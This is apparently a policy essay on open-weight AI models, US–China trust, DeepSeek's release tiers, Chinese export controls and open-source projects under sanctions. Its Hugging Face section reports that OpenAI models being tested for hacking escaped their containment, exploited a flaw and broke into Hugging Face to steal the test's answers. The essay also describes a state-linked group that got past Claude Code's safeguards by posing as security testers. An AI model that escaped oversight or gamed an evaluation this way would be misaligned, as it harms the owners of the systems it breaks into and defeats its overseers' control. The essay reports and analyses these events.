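DeepSeek's tiers compare a release with what is already available. If a stronger hacking model is free to download, holding back a weaker one protects hardly anyone. A weakness of this approach is that other companies' decisions can change a model's tier. Suppose that in some dangerous area the strongest open model scores 50, the leading closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's candidate scores 60, which puts it in L2. If a less careful company then publishes a model that scores 65, the candidate drops to L1 and needs only an ordinary evaluation. Several companies with the same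 policy could raise the level of open models step by step, with no single step looking large. DeepSeek seems aware of this, since it intends to record both the risk each release adds by itself and its contribution to the cumulative risk.

Assessing a model's inclinations is also less useful for open weights than for a hosted service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports DeepSeek's view that a model able but not inclined to deceive differs from one that would deceive. Users who download the weights can erase that difference by retraining the model. Testing without guardrails removes the filters on DeepSeek's servers but leaves the refusals the model learned in training. 程's account of DeepSeek's policy mentions no test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, in which researchers retrained the model to be harmful.

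The policy would probably not have delayed the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had just paid Concordia AI to examine. Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open models, so it would have been in L1. The stricter rules will matter when DeepSeek next has the strongest open model in one of the four areas. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

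The policy's status is also in some doubt. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though users had saved copies. Its article gives no reason. DeepSeek may have removed it to correct something, but a company can easily change a voluntary policy.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, closed American models broke into Hugging Face, which used an open Chinese model to investigate. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model could attack software, and had made them less likely than usual to refuse such work. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 problems based on real flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

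OpenAI had meant to keep the models away from the internet, but its technical report confirms that they got around the controls and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer with an internet connection. They were looking for the answers to the test. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and reached the database that held those answers.

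Hugging Face shut the intruder out two days later without knowing who it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its platform. It reported the intrusion to the police. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible.

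News reports differ on how Hugging Face used the Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company used it to detect the attack and understand its extent. Hugging Face itself says an automated system, which sorts security alerts with an unnamed language model, detected the intrusion. The company then used GLM-5.2 to work out what the intruder had done. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* also separates detection from investigation.

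The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models on the providers' servers, which meant submitting the attacker's commands and code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model reconstructed the sequence of events, identified which credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send any of the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

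That is a concrete benefit to weigh against the risks of open models. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to argue that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to a second Fortune article (2026). But the disclosure itself says that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

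GLM-5.2 was useful because it would analyze attack code for any user, but that would also make it useful to a criminal. Developers of closed models could instead give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, much as Anthropic first did with Mythos. That would probably serve a large American company well, but a small firm, or one in a country that American developers do not serve, could wait a long time for approval in the middle of an attack.

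Chatham House argues that the incident shows that controlling who may have which models helps little. The models that escaped were American and ran on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them. This is a good objection to judging a model's safety by its country of origin, but it does not show that open release is safe, since anyone who downloaded a model as capable as OpenAI's could deliberately use it to attack a target.

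Criminals and spies have also used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group got around the safeguards by claiming to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims, which nobody could have done if the group had run an open model on its own computers. Open models were weaker then than the Claude models the group used, but by the middle of 2026 it could download one that was roughly as capable.

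## Whether open release changes what governments believe about each other

The decision to publish a model's weights might reveal more about the intentions of its home government than inspecting the weights, which reveals very little. If well-meaning governments were the only ones that would let their companies give away their best work, a release would be a reason to trust the government that allowed it, even if nobody tested the model.

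### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out the theory behind this argument in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, each of two states is either cooperative or competitive. A cooperative state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, as in the trust dilemma. A competitive state would rather exploit its rival's restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's.

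Promises do little to improve the estimate, because a competitive state has just as much reason to make them. A costly signal can do more, because a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd applied this idea to the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, whatever NATO did. This announcement was much harder to dismiss, because a government that planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

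A gesture can also be too risky for a cooperative state to make, because it would leave the state defenceless if its rival turned out to be competitive.

To apply this to AI, suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival state is cooperative. Let *a* be the probability that a cooperative state would allow open release and *b* the probability that a competitive one would. After a release, the official should put the chance that the rival is cooperative at

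0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| | Cooperative states release | Competitive states release | Estimate after a release | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release costs a competitive state little | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Release costs a competitive state a lot | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, restraint was the better choice only if the rival had at least a 2/3 chance of also holding back. If cooperative states always hold back and competitive ones never do, the official would still favour racing at a 53% estimate that the rival is cooperative, but would favour restraint at 86%. A deeply suspicious official who starts at 10% would reach only 40% after the more informative release and 11% after the less informative one, both below the 2/3 threshold.

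When nearly every state would release its models, a refusal is much more informative than a release. In the first row, a release raises the estimate by 3 percentage points and a refusal lowers it by 17. A country that has published its models for years may therefore lose more trust by stopping than it gained by publishing.

Repeating a signal that is easy to send does not help much either. Five releases would raise the estimate from 50% to about 64% if each were independent evidence, and by less if the same commercial motives explain all five.

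### What a release costs a competitive state

Nobody has measured these probabilities for China or the United States, but we can ask which row of the table fits better. Publishing their models does cost Chinese companies money. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, profits in China's AI industry are weak because the strategy of publishing open models relies largely on future revenue.

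But a sacrifice is evidence of a state's intentions only if it would hurt a competitive state more than a cooperative one. Lost revenue hurts a company equally under either kind of government, and a competitive government might even welcome the loss if it also forced American companies to cut their prices. Such a government also gives up little of military value through open release as long as its rival's companies have stronger models. China's position is therefore probably closer to the first row.

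An American company that published its best model would give up a lead, so a competitive government would be very reluctant to allow it. But a cooperative government might also forbid the release, for fear that criminals and terrorists would use the model. Suppose a cooperative United States would allow such a release with probability 0.05 and a competitive one with probability 0.01. A release would then raise China's estimate of the probability that the United States is cooperative from 50% to 83%, but releases would be rare under either kind of government. A refusal would lower the estimate only to 49%, so American secrecy alone is weak evidence of hostility.

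A release also may not reflect a government decision, because companies publish the models. Their government may have approved the release, failed to notice it or lacked the power to object. A release is better evidence about a government that had to decide whether to allow it. Chinese export controls could therefore make Chinese releases more informative, because each release of a controlled model would need Beijing's consent.

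### Reactions to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot app reached the top of Apple's American download chart a week later. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry but also welcomed cheaper AI. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January. Taiwan, Australia and several American states, including Texas, soon banned the company's products from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again at the end of April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

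Most of these measures applied to the app and website, which send data to servers in China, not to privately run copies of the weights. Microsoft made the same distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, but the company was offering R1 to customers on its own cloud service. Open weights made the model acceptable to Microsoft without making the company trust DeepSeek. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, making no distinction by country.

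American legislators went further. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology from China. Critics thought it could make downloading R1 a crime. In February, two members of the House proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices. Neither bill had become law by the end of the year, but the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. The 2026 order to civilian agencies covers Chinese AI more generally.

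### Reactions to Kimi K3

Two weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chan described why it had alarmed Washington. Many people had expected China to need many months, perhaps more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, but K3 suggested that this "might be around the corner". Many had also doubted that Chinese hardware could train models with trillions of parameters. By Chan's rough estimate, Chinese models offered 90% of the abilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost, which threatened companies that had borrowed and spent heavily expecting to charge high fees.

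The US government's formal response has been fairly restrained. It ran the joint tests with Britain, Congress advanced its bill to promote American open models, and House committees published their warnings, but by early December there was no general ban on private companies running Chinese models. Commercial interests probably had more to do with this than trust, since Nvidia, Microsoft and others had publicly opposed restrictions.

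Few American officials, if any, seem to have publicly treated K3's release as a sign of Chinese goodwill. Some officials' opinions of China may have improved without their saying so, because they have political reasons to sound tough. But the public reactions were tests, warnings and plans to compete, as we would expect if officials thought a China motivated by competition rather than goodwill would also have released the model.

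### Openness or capability

R1 and K3 were both open and surprisingly capable, so neither case alone shows which quality governments reacted to. Before R1, Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023, and in December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1. Governments did not rush to ban Qwen or V3. They acted once a Chinese model matched leading American ones in reasoning and millions of people installed DeepSeek's app, although the company's policy on openness had not changed.

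Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos private, yet the model caused the same kind of alarm in Beijing as powerful open models did in Washington. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own version.

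The American government was worried enough about Mythos to restrict it too. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and the related Fable model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. The government lifted the export controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards.

These comparisons suggest that capability causes most of the alarm, while openness affects what officials worry about. They worry about who might misuse an open model and about depending on its developer's country, whereas with a closed foreign model they worry about losing access or having it used as a weapon against them. The evidence is thin, because the models also differed in price, popularity and timing. But if openness were strongly reassuring, the more capable open releases should have drawn a warmer response than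 closed models of similar strength, and there is little sign that they did.

### Can China still close its models?

Publishing one model does not commit the developer or its government to publish the next. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met with leading AI companies and, according to The Straits Times, discussed limits on both closed and more open models, though these might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the national security law and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups.

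Chinese legal experts had already discussed a graded system for open-source AI at a roundtable in May. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the state would bar the public release of the most sensitive frontier models or keep them within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, so the idea was at least respectable, though it was not government policy.

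TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials also asked companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from producing advanced chips based on Chinese designs.

The draft that emerged on 16 October was milder than these discussions suggested. It would revise China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above the size threshold.

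A company needs a licence to export a technology on the restricted list, and the draft makes some licences very easy to get. Xinhua reported the commerce ministry's explanation of how the draft would apply to different kinds of export.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, more or less as soon as the company files |
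| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but an automatic one may be available |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Offers a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence needed |
| Exports technology that is already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
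| Exports AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |

These rules would make it easier for a company to publish a 3-trillion-parameter model openly than to install it privately for one foreign customer. The draft also offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad, which goes against the idea of shutting out foreign manufacturers. These provisions support Beijing's claim that it still wants openness.

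The exceptions depend on a model's training data and abilities, as well as its size. 玉渊谭天's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says that a model trained on what Chinese law classes as "core" national data would be banned from export whatever its size. A model trained on less sensitive "important" data would need a licence.

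A parameter count is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep making smaller models more capable, so a model with 1.5 trillion parameters could be more capable than an older one with 3 trillion. The separate test for world-leading capabilities could cover such a model, but it would leave more to officials' judgement, and foreigners would find their decisions harder to predict.

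The state-linked explainer contrasts China's approach with American controls that treat countries differently, but China's approach also favours some countries. The commerce ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the AI organisation that China founded, and the United States is not a member. For that reason, the Indonesian government may find the draft reassuring, while the US government may see it as a way to recruit partners.

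### The draft's status and the first test

China has not adopted the draft, as far as public announcements show. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. Previous revisions took longer. China proposed controls on battery technology in January 2025, for example, and adopted them in July. In its translation of the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, CSET interprets the battery controls as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that field. China cannot be as confident about AI as a whole, though it can be about open models.

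One part of the notice, a registration requirement, applied immediately. Until the final rules take effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. This gives Beijing a record of who is exporting what, but registering does not give exporters permission.

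Early experience suggests that the register has not stopped open releases. The CCTV-affiliated account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews, notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the announcement did not open a new market. State-linked media also had an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

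Moonshot's next model is better evidence because anyone can check that it is available. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company had put the weights on Hugging Face. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that the model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, well above the proposed limit. Beijing let a company publish a model of the size it was proposing to control less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

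This is a somewhat stronger signal than earlier releases, because the government had just shown that it was paying attention, but it is still weak. A competitive government might also allow the release to keep foreign users, and the ministry can change the rules at any time to make an automatic licence discretionary. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke made a similar judgement in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing was "making clear that it can" shut off the outflow, though it was not doing so.

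American officials imposed controls that affected Anthropic's foreign customers in June, so they can hardly treat the draft as uniquely Chinese behaviour. Each government can now cite the other's controls as a reason for its own. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the Chinese proposal could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies.

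### Companies that closed their best models

Companies have not treated openness as a binding commitment either. In its founding announcement in 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world. It has kept the weights of its leading language models private since GPT-3 in 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2024 that open source was the best path for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, the company kept the weights of the first model in its new Muse series private.

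Chinese companies have moved both toward and away from open release, as Alibaba did with its Qwen models, and DeepSeek's new policy allows exceptions. If profits stay weak, investors will probably put more pressure on start-ups to sell access to their best models instead of publishing them.

These changes make past openness a poor guide to a company's future behaviour, and an even poorer guide to its government's. They also make it harder to interpret a company's decision to end open release. When a Chinese company stops publishing, an American official may suspect a secret military purpose, but the company may just want to recover its training costs or avoid helping criminals. A published release policy, applied consistently, could reduce this confusion because outsiders could check whether a refusal fitted the stated reasons.

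### What surveys measure

Opinion surveys provide only indirect evidence, because most measure trust in AI in general. In an Edelman poll of about 5,000 people in five countries in late 2025, 87% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Respondents in China may have been thinking of Chinese models, and those in the United States of ChatGPT, so the difference does not show that people trust one country's models more than another's.

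Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* gives older Edelman figures for the United States, where trust had fallen from 50% to 35% since 2019, but does not state the sample or the question wording. Coverage of an Edelman survey in March 2024 described the same numbers as trust in AI companies rather than in the technology. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told Defense One that low trust could slow American adoption while China pulled ahead. Her claim is about competition, and the survey did not measure Americans' trust in China.

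A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 came closer to the subject. Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China, how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. But someone who thinks China regulates AI badly may still expect it to keep an agreement, and Pew did not ask whether open models affected people's trust.

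None of these surveys measures trust between governments. There also appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that asked American or Chinese officials about each other before and after an open release. An experiment could describe the same foreign model to officials as either open or closed, vary its capability and country of origin, and ask how likely they thought the government of that country was to honour an agreement. But officials might not act the way they answer. For now, the best evidence of what they believe is what their governments do after a release, though those actions also reflect commercial lobbying, domestic politics and fear of the model itself.

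## How shared software and chip projects have fared under political conflict

Engineers from rival states were building open-source software together long before companies published AI models, so their projects give a longer record of how political conflict affects shared work. The code may stay available, the engineers may keep working together, and the governments may come to trust each other more, but none of these outcomes guarantees another. For example, a programmer can download a program whose maintainers are no longer allowed to accept that programmer's corrections.

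### GitHub in sanctioned territories

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the largest website for storing and developing code. A project keeps its files and their history in a repository, which can be public or private. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which maintainers accept or reject.

In July 2019, GitHub restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. GeekWire reported that they lost access to private repositories and paid accounts but could still use public ones. In January 2021, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* that the US government had licensed it to restore all services in Iran.

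Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, followed 5,743 users in Iran who had registered before the restrictions or early in them. About a third showed no activity while the restrictions applied, and almost 96% of that group returned afterwards. The method practically guaranteed a high rate of return, because the sample included only people who had contributed something in 2022. It left out any Iranian who gave up on GitHub in 2019 and never came back.

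Fan and colleagues also say that the 3,748 users who stayed active throughout found a way around the sanctions, but many probably did not need one, since public repositories were still open to them. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (2026) provides better evidence that Iranians kept taking part. It found that Persian-language discussion on GitHub rose between 2015 and 2025, and it did not depend on who was active in 2022, though some of the writers presumably lived outside Iran.

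GitHub now treats the sanctioned territories very differently from one another.

| Where the user lives | What GitHub offers |
|---|---|
| Iran | All services, under the American licence |
| Cuba | Generally all services |
| Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | Free public repositories for personal use, but no private repositories or paid services |
| North Korea | Nothing |

The company bases its restrictions on a user's location, not nationality. It also believes the law forbids it from letting restricted users download their own private repositories, so those users must depend on copies they made beforehand.

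In 2022, GitHub suspended the accounts of some Russian developers who had links to sanctioned companies. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) quotes a maintainer of Quick, a tool for testing software, who found that pull requests from suspended Russians had disappeared without warning. Code that Quick had already accepted was safe, because everyone who copies a repository also gets its history. The pull requests and their discussion threads were on GitHub's servers, where one company could remove them.

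### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

RISC-V, pronounced "risk five", is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out and the rules for how software gives them. Companies that follow this standard can build entirely different processors. Krste Asanović and two students at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010. Anyone may use it for free, whereas companies need a licence to design chips with the instruction sets of Intel or the British company Arm.

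The RISC-V Foundation, which maintained the standard, was an American organisation with more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. As the trade conflict between the United States and China grew in 2019, several foreign members worried about American restrictions, according to Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. The organisation incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020 as RISC-V International.

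Accounts of why RISC-V International made the move differ in emphasis. Its *History of RISC-V* maintains that no export restriction applied to the standard and that the move was not a response to any one country. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* says more bluntly that the organisation wanted to avoid possible breaches of American sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. Asanović told NPR that India, Europe and Japan, as well as China, had been "very worried about U.S. controlling the technology", as reported by Feng (2026) in *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry*.

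The work continued after the move. CSIS reports that membership grew from 236 in 2019 to over 4,600 in 2025, but the organisation made joining easier in 2020, which explains part of the growth. The technical results are stronger evidence. In 2024 the members agreed on a common baseline, called RVA23, so that the same software can run on different companies' chips. Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V processor cores that year, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it is adapting CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its chips, to work with RISC-V processors.

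### The American debate about RISC-V

The RISC-V foundation's move to Switzerland did not end U.S. government concerns about the open chip standard. Members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to the commerce secretary that China's involvement had the "explicit purpose of undermining U.S. export controls". The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks.

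CSET argued that year that controls on RISC-V would probably fail. The AI chips that the United States restricts usually have their own instruction sets, so RISC-V did not yet weaken the controls on them, though it might once ordinary processors became powerful enough to need export licences. But because RISC-V's standards body was Swiss, the American government could not stop it from publishing or from admitting Chinese companies. The government could only forbid American companies to take part. Controls on Huawei had already driven American companies out of important telecommunications standards bodies in 2019, and the Commerce Department had to create an exemption to let them back in.

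The strongest argument on the other side is that a free standard saves China a lot of work. Serge Leef, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought it "not unlikely" that RISC-V would save China 20 years of engineering. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET agreed in Feng's report that RISC-V helps Chinese companies innovate faster, but pointed out that it does not give them a finished design. CSIS adds that companies need not reveal confidential technology to work on the standard, because they compete on the chips they build with it.

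In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Commerce Department to consider applying its power over "deemed exports" to American companies that contribute to projects in which blacklisted Chinese companies hold governing positions. Under this power, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export. According to *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), his target was membership organisations run by large companies, not open source in general. He thought these organisations often called themselves open source without deserving the name.

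Warner wrote that Chinese companies made up "nearly half" of RISC-V's board. That may never have been accurate, and it was not in late November 2026, when RISC-V International listed 22 directors, six of them from organisations based in China. Warner may have been thinking of the premier members, the top class of membership. CSIS counted 24 of these in 2025, 12 of them Chinese. His more specific point was correct, since Huawei and Phytium, both on the American export blacklist, had directors.

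They still had directors on the board in November 2026, alongside those from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. So engineers from these companies have kept working on a common standard through seven years of chip controls. The organisation's chief executive, Andrea Gallo, told Swissinfo that it complies fully with trade rules "in every country". That will become difficult if two countries' rules conflict.

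Shen (2026) reports in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research* that Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning went further in July 2026, saying that people who work on RISC-V make friends and so promote friendship between countries. Alibaba designs RISC-V chips and owns the newspaper that published the article. Engineers who work together on RISC-V probably do become friends, but in their letters, members of Congress treated this cooperation as part of the problem. The organisation kept its members' confidence by moving out of one government's reach, which did not require any government to trust another.

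### Russian maintainers of the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and, in modified form, Android phones. Thousands of people contribute to the kernel, and maintainers look after different parts of it. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its leading developers, removed 11 Russians from the list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". They could return if they provided "sufficient documentation", according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

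Another maintainer, James Bottomley, explained some days later that the restrictions applied to people whose employer, or its owner, was on the US Treasury's sanctions list. A removed maintainer would have to show that he did not work for such a company. The Insider found that one of the 11 used an email address at a subsidiary of Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and another used one at a Russian equipment manufacturer, but a third had only an address at a public email service. New US sanctions on providing software services to Russia had taken effect the month before.

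The code these maintainers had looked after stayed in the kernel, and anyone in Russia could still download it. But in *projects are left without maintainers*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, alison (2024) pointed out that some hardware drivers had lost their only maintainer. Software without a maintainer keeps working for a while, but flaws accumulate because nobody is responsible for fixing them.

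The way the change was made also damaged trust among the developers. Several complained that it had skipped the project's usual public review, and one asked who would be next. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, attributed the protests to Russian "troll factories" and asked whether his critics expected a Finn to support Russian aggression. Some of the protesters probably were trolls, but others had a reasonable complaint about procedure. The Russian government then proposed a separate Linux community open to any country that wished to join.

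Huawei's experience shows that a company's ability to contribute to open-source projects depends heavily on the kind of sanction it faces. In late 2020, more than a year after the Commerce Department blacklisted it, Huawei contributed more changes to a new version of the Linux kernel than any other company. The Commerce Department restricts exports and, as Warner's letter confirms, has generally not applied its rules to published open-source code. The Treasury's list can bar Americans from all dealings with a company. If the United States moved Huawei from the Commerce list to the Treasury list, Huawei's engineers could lose their place in the kernel project within days, even with no change in their code or conduct.

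### Shared AI software

American and Chinese engineers also work on the same software for running AI models. DeepSeek said in April 2025 that it trained its models with PyTorch and had built its system for serving them to users from an early copy of vLLM. It had changed that copy so much that publishing it would not be useful, so it promised to contribute its improvements to existing projects instead. Huawei engineers help maintain an extension that lets vLLM run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

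Under this arrangement, American companies get DeepSeek's improvements for free, and Chinese companies get a well-tested program that makes Huawei's chips a better substitute for the Nvidia chips they cannot buy. Warner worries about Chinese companies benefiting in this way, and he names the PyTorch Foundation alongside RISC-V in his letter.

It is hard to say how much of this software Chinese engineers write. The Chinese company Ant Group estimated in September 2025 that 18% of about 360,000 developers in open-source AI projects were in China and 24% in the United States. Reliable figures for PyTorch or vLLM alone are harder to find, because contributors need not give their country or employer and many Chinese engineers work for American companies. In his letter, Warner mentions only that Chinese companies are members of the foundation, and a company can pay for membership without contributing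 much code.

Some researchers use the time of day to guess where programmers are. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often GitHub users copied the repositories of DeepSeek-R1, Llama and other models. It assigns copies made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, a copy made at noon in Paris or 9 a.m. in New York would be counted as Chinese. Users who copy a repository also don't necessarily improve it.

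### China's alternatives

China has prepared in case its programmers lose access to foreign projects. An early warning came in 2019, when American controls cut Huawei off from Google's apps and services for new phones. It could still use the open-source part of Android, but few customers outside China wanted a phone without Google's app store. Huawei developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and later versions dropped support for Android apps.

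Other Chinese alternatives cover most of what a programmer needs. Gitee stores code, like GitHub, and in 2020 the Chinese government chose a group led by Gitee to build a national platform. The OpenAtom Foundation, created the same year, looks after open-source projects that companies donate, including Huawei's version of Linux. Alibaba's ModelScope distributes AI models. Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore do much the same job as PyTorch.

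RISC-V also serves as a hedge. CSIS describes a patent alliance formed by nine Chinese chip companies in 2023 and XiangShan, a processor designed by scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But Che (2022), in *Tech war*, warned that even with a free instruction set, Chinese designers would still need chip-design software, a market American companies dominate. The United States restricted sales of that software to China in May 2025, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a trade truce.

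A domestic platform also exposes its users to interference from their own government. In May 2022 Gitee hid its public repositories until staff had reviewed them, and many programmers suspected censorship. Chinese companies have to weigh the risk of losing GitHub against the risk of relying on Gitee, and many keep code on both.

These alternatives could ease the rivalry by making a country less afraid of sanctions, or worsen it by reducing what that country would lose if cooperation ended. Asanović thinks that if the United States somehow withheld RISC-V, China would create its own open standard, and engineers would then have fewer reasons to work together. So far Chinese companies have mostly developed alternatives while still taking part in shared projects. Huawei, for example, promotes MindSpore but also belongs to the foundation that oversees PyTorch.

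### The xz Utils backdoor

Open projects let strangers earn responsibility through their work, and someone exploited this in xz Utils, a file-compression program that comes with almost every version of Linux. For years one unpaid Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful corrections. In 2022 several accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. By early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the program.

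One of these versions, from February 2024, contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it altered the remote login software so that anyone with a particular secret key could take control of the computer. Testers without the key could not have triggered it, and hidden behaviour in AI models poses the same difficulty.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on xz, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz. On 29 March, about five weeks after the release, he published his findings. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, and their developers removed it within days.

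Supporters of openness can fairly claim this as a success. Freund could investigate without permission, and others could check his findings the same day. If xz had been a closed product, he could have reported slow logins, but the attacker, as the product's maker, would have been much better placed than he was to find the cause.

But Freund was also lucky, since a more efficient backdoor might not have slowed anything down. Nobody had found it by reading the code. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful part as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged version that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository. Openness protects users better if distributors build programs from the public code themselves and check that the package matches.

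The case counts more heavily against the idea that working together reveals intentions. More than two years of competent help looked like proof of commitment, but any intelligence service could afford to pay a programmer for that long, so in Kydd's terms the signal was cheap for a hostile state to imitate. Excluding contributors from rival countries would not have solved the problem, because nobody knew where Jia Tan lived.

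Many specialists suspect a state because the operation took so much patience, but nobody has proved that any state was responsible. Most of Jia Tan's changes carry China's time zone, though anyone can set a computer to the wrong time zone. A few changes carry an Eastern European one, and the working hours fit Eastern Europe at least as well as China.

### Why working code says little about trust

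Published code survived every one of these disputes because many people already had copies and the licences allowed them to keep using it. Neither condition depended on good relations between the governments. This supports the argument that open release gives users of AI models secure access.

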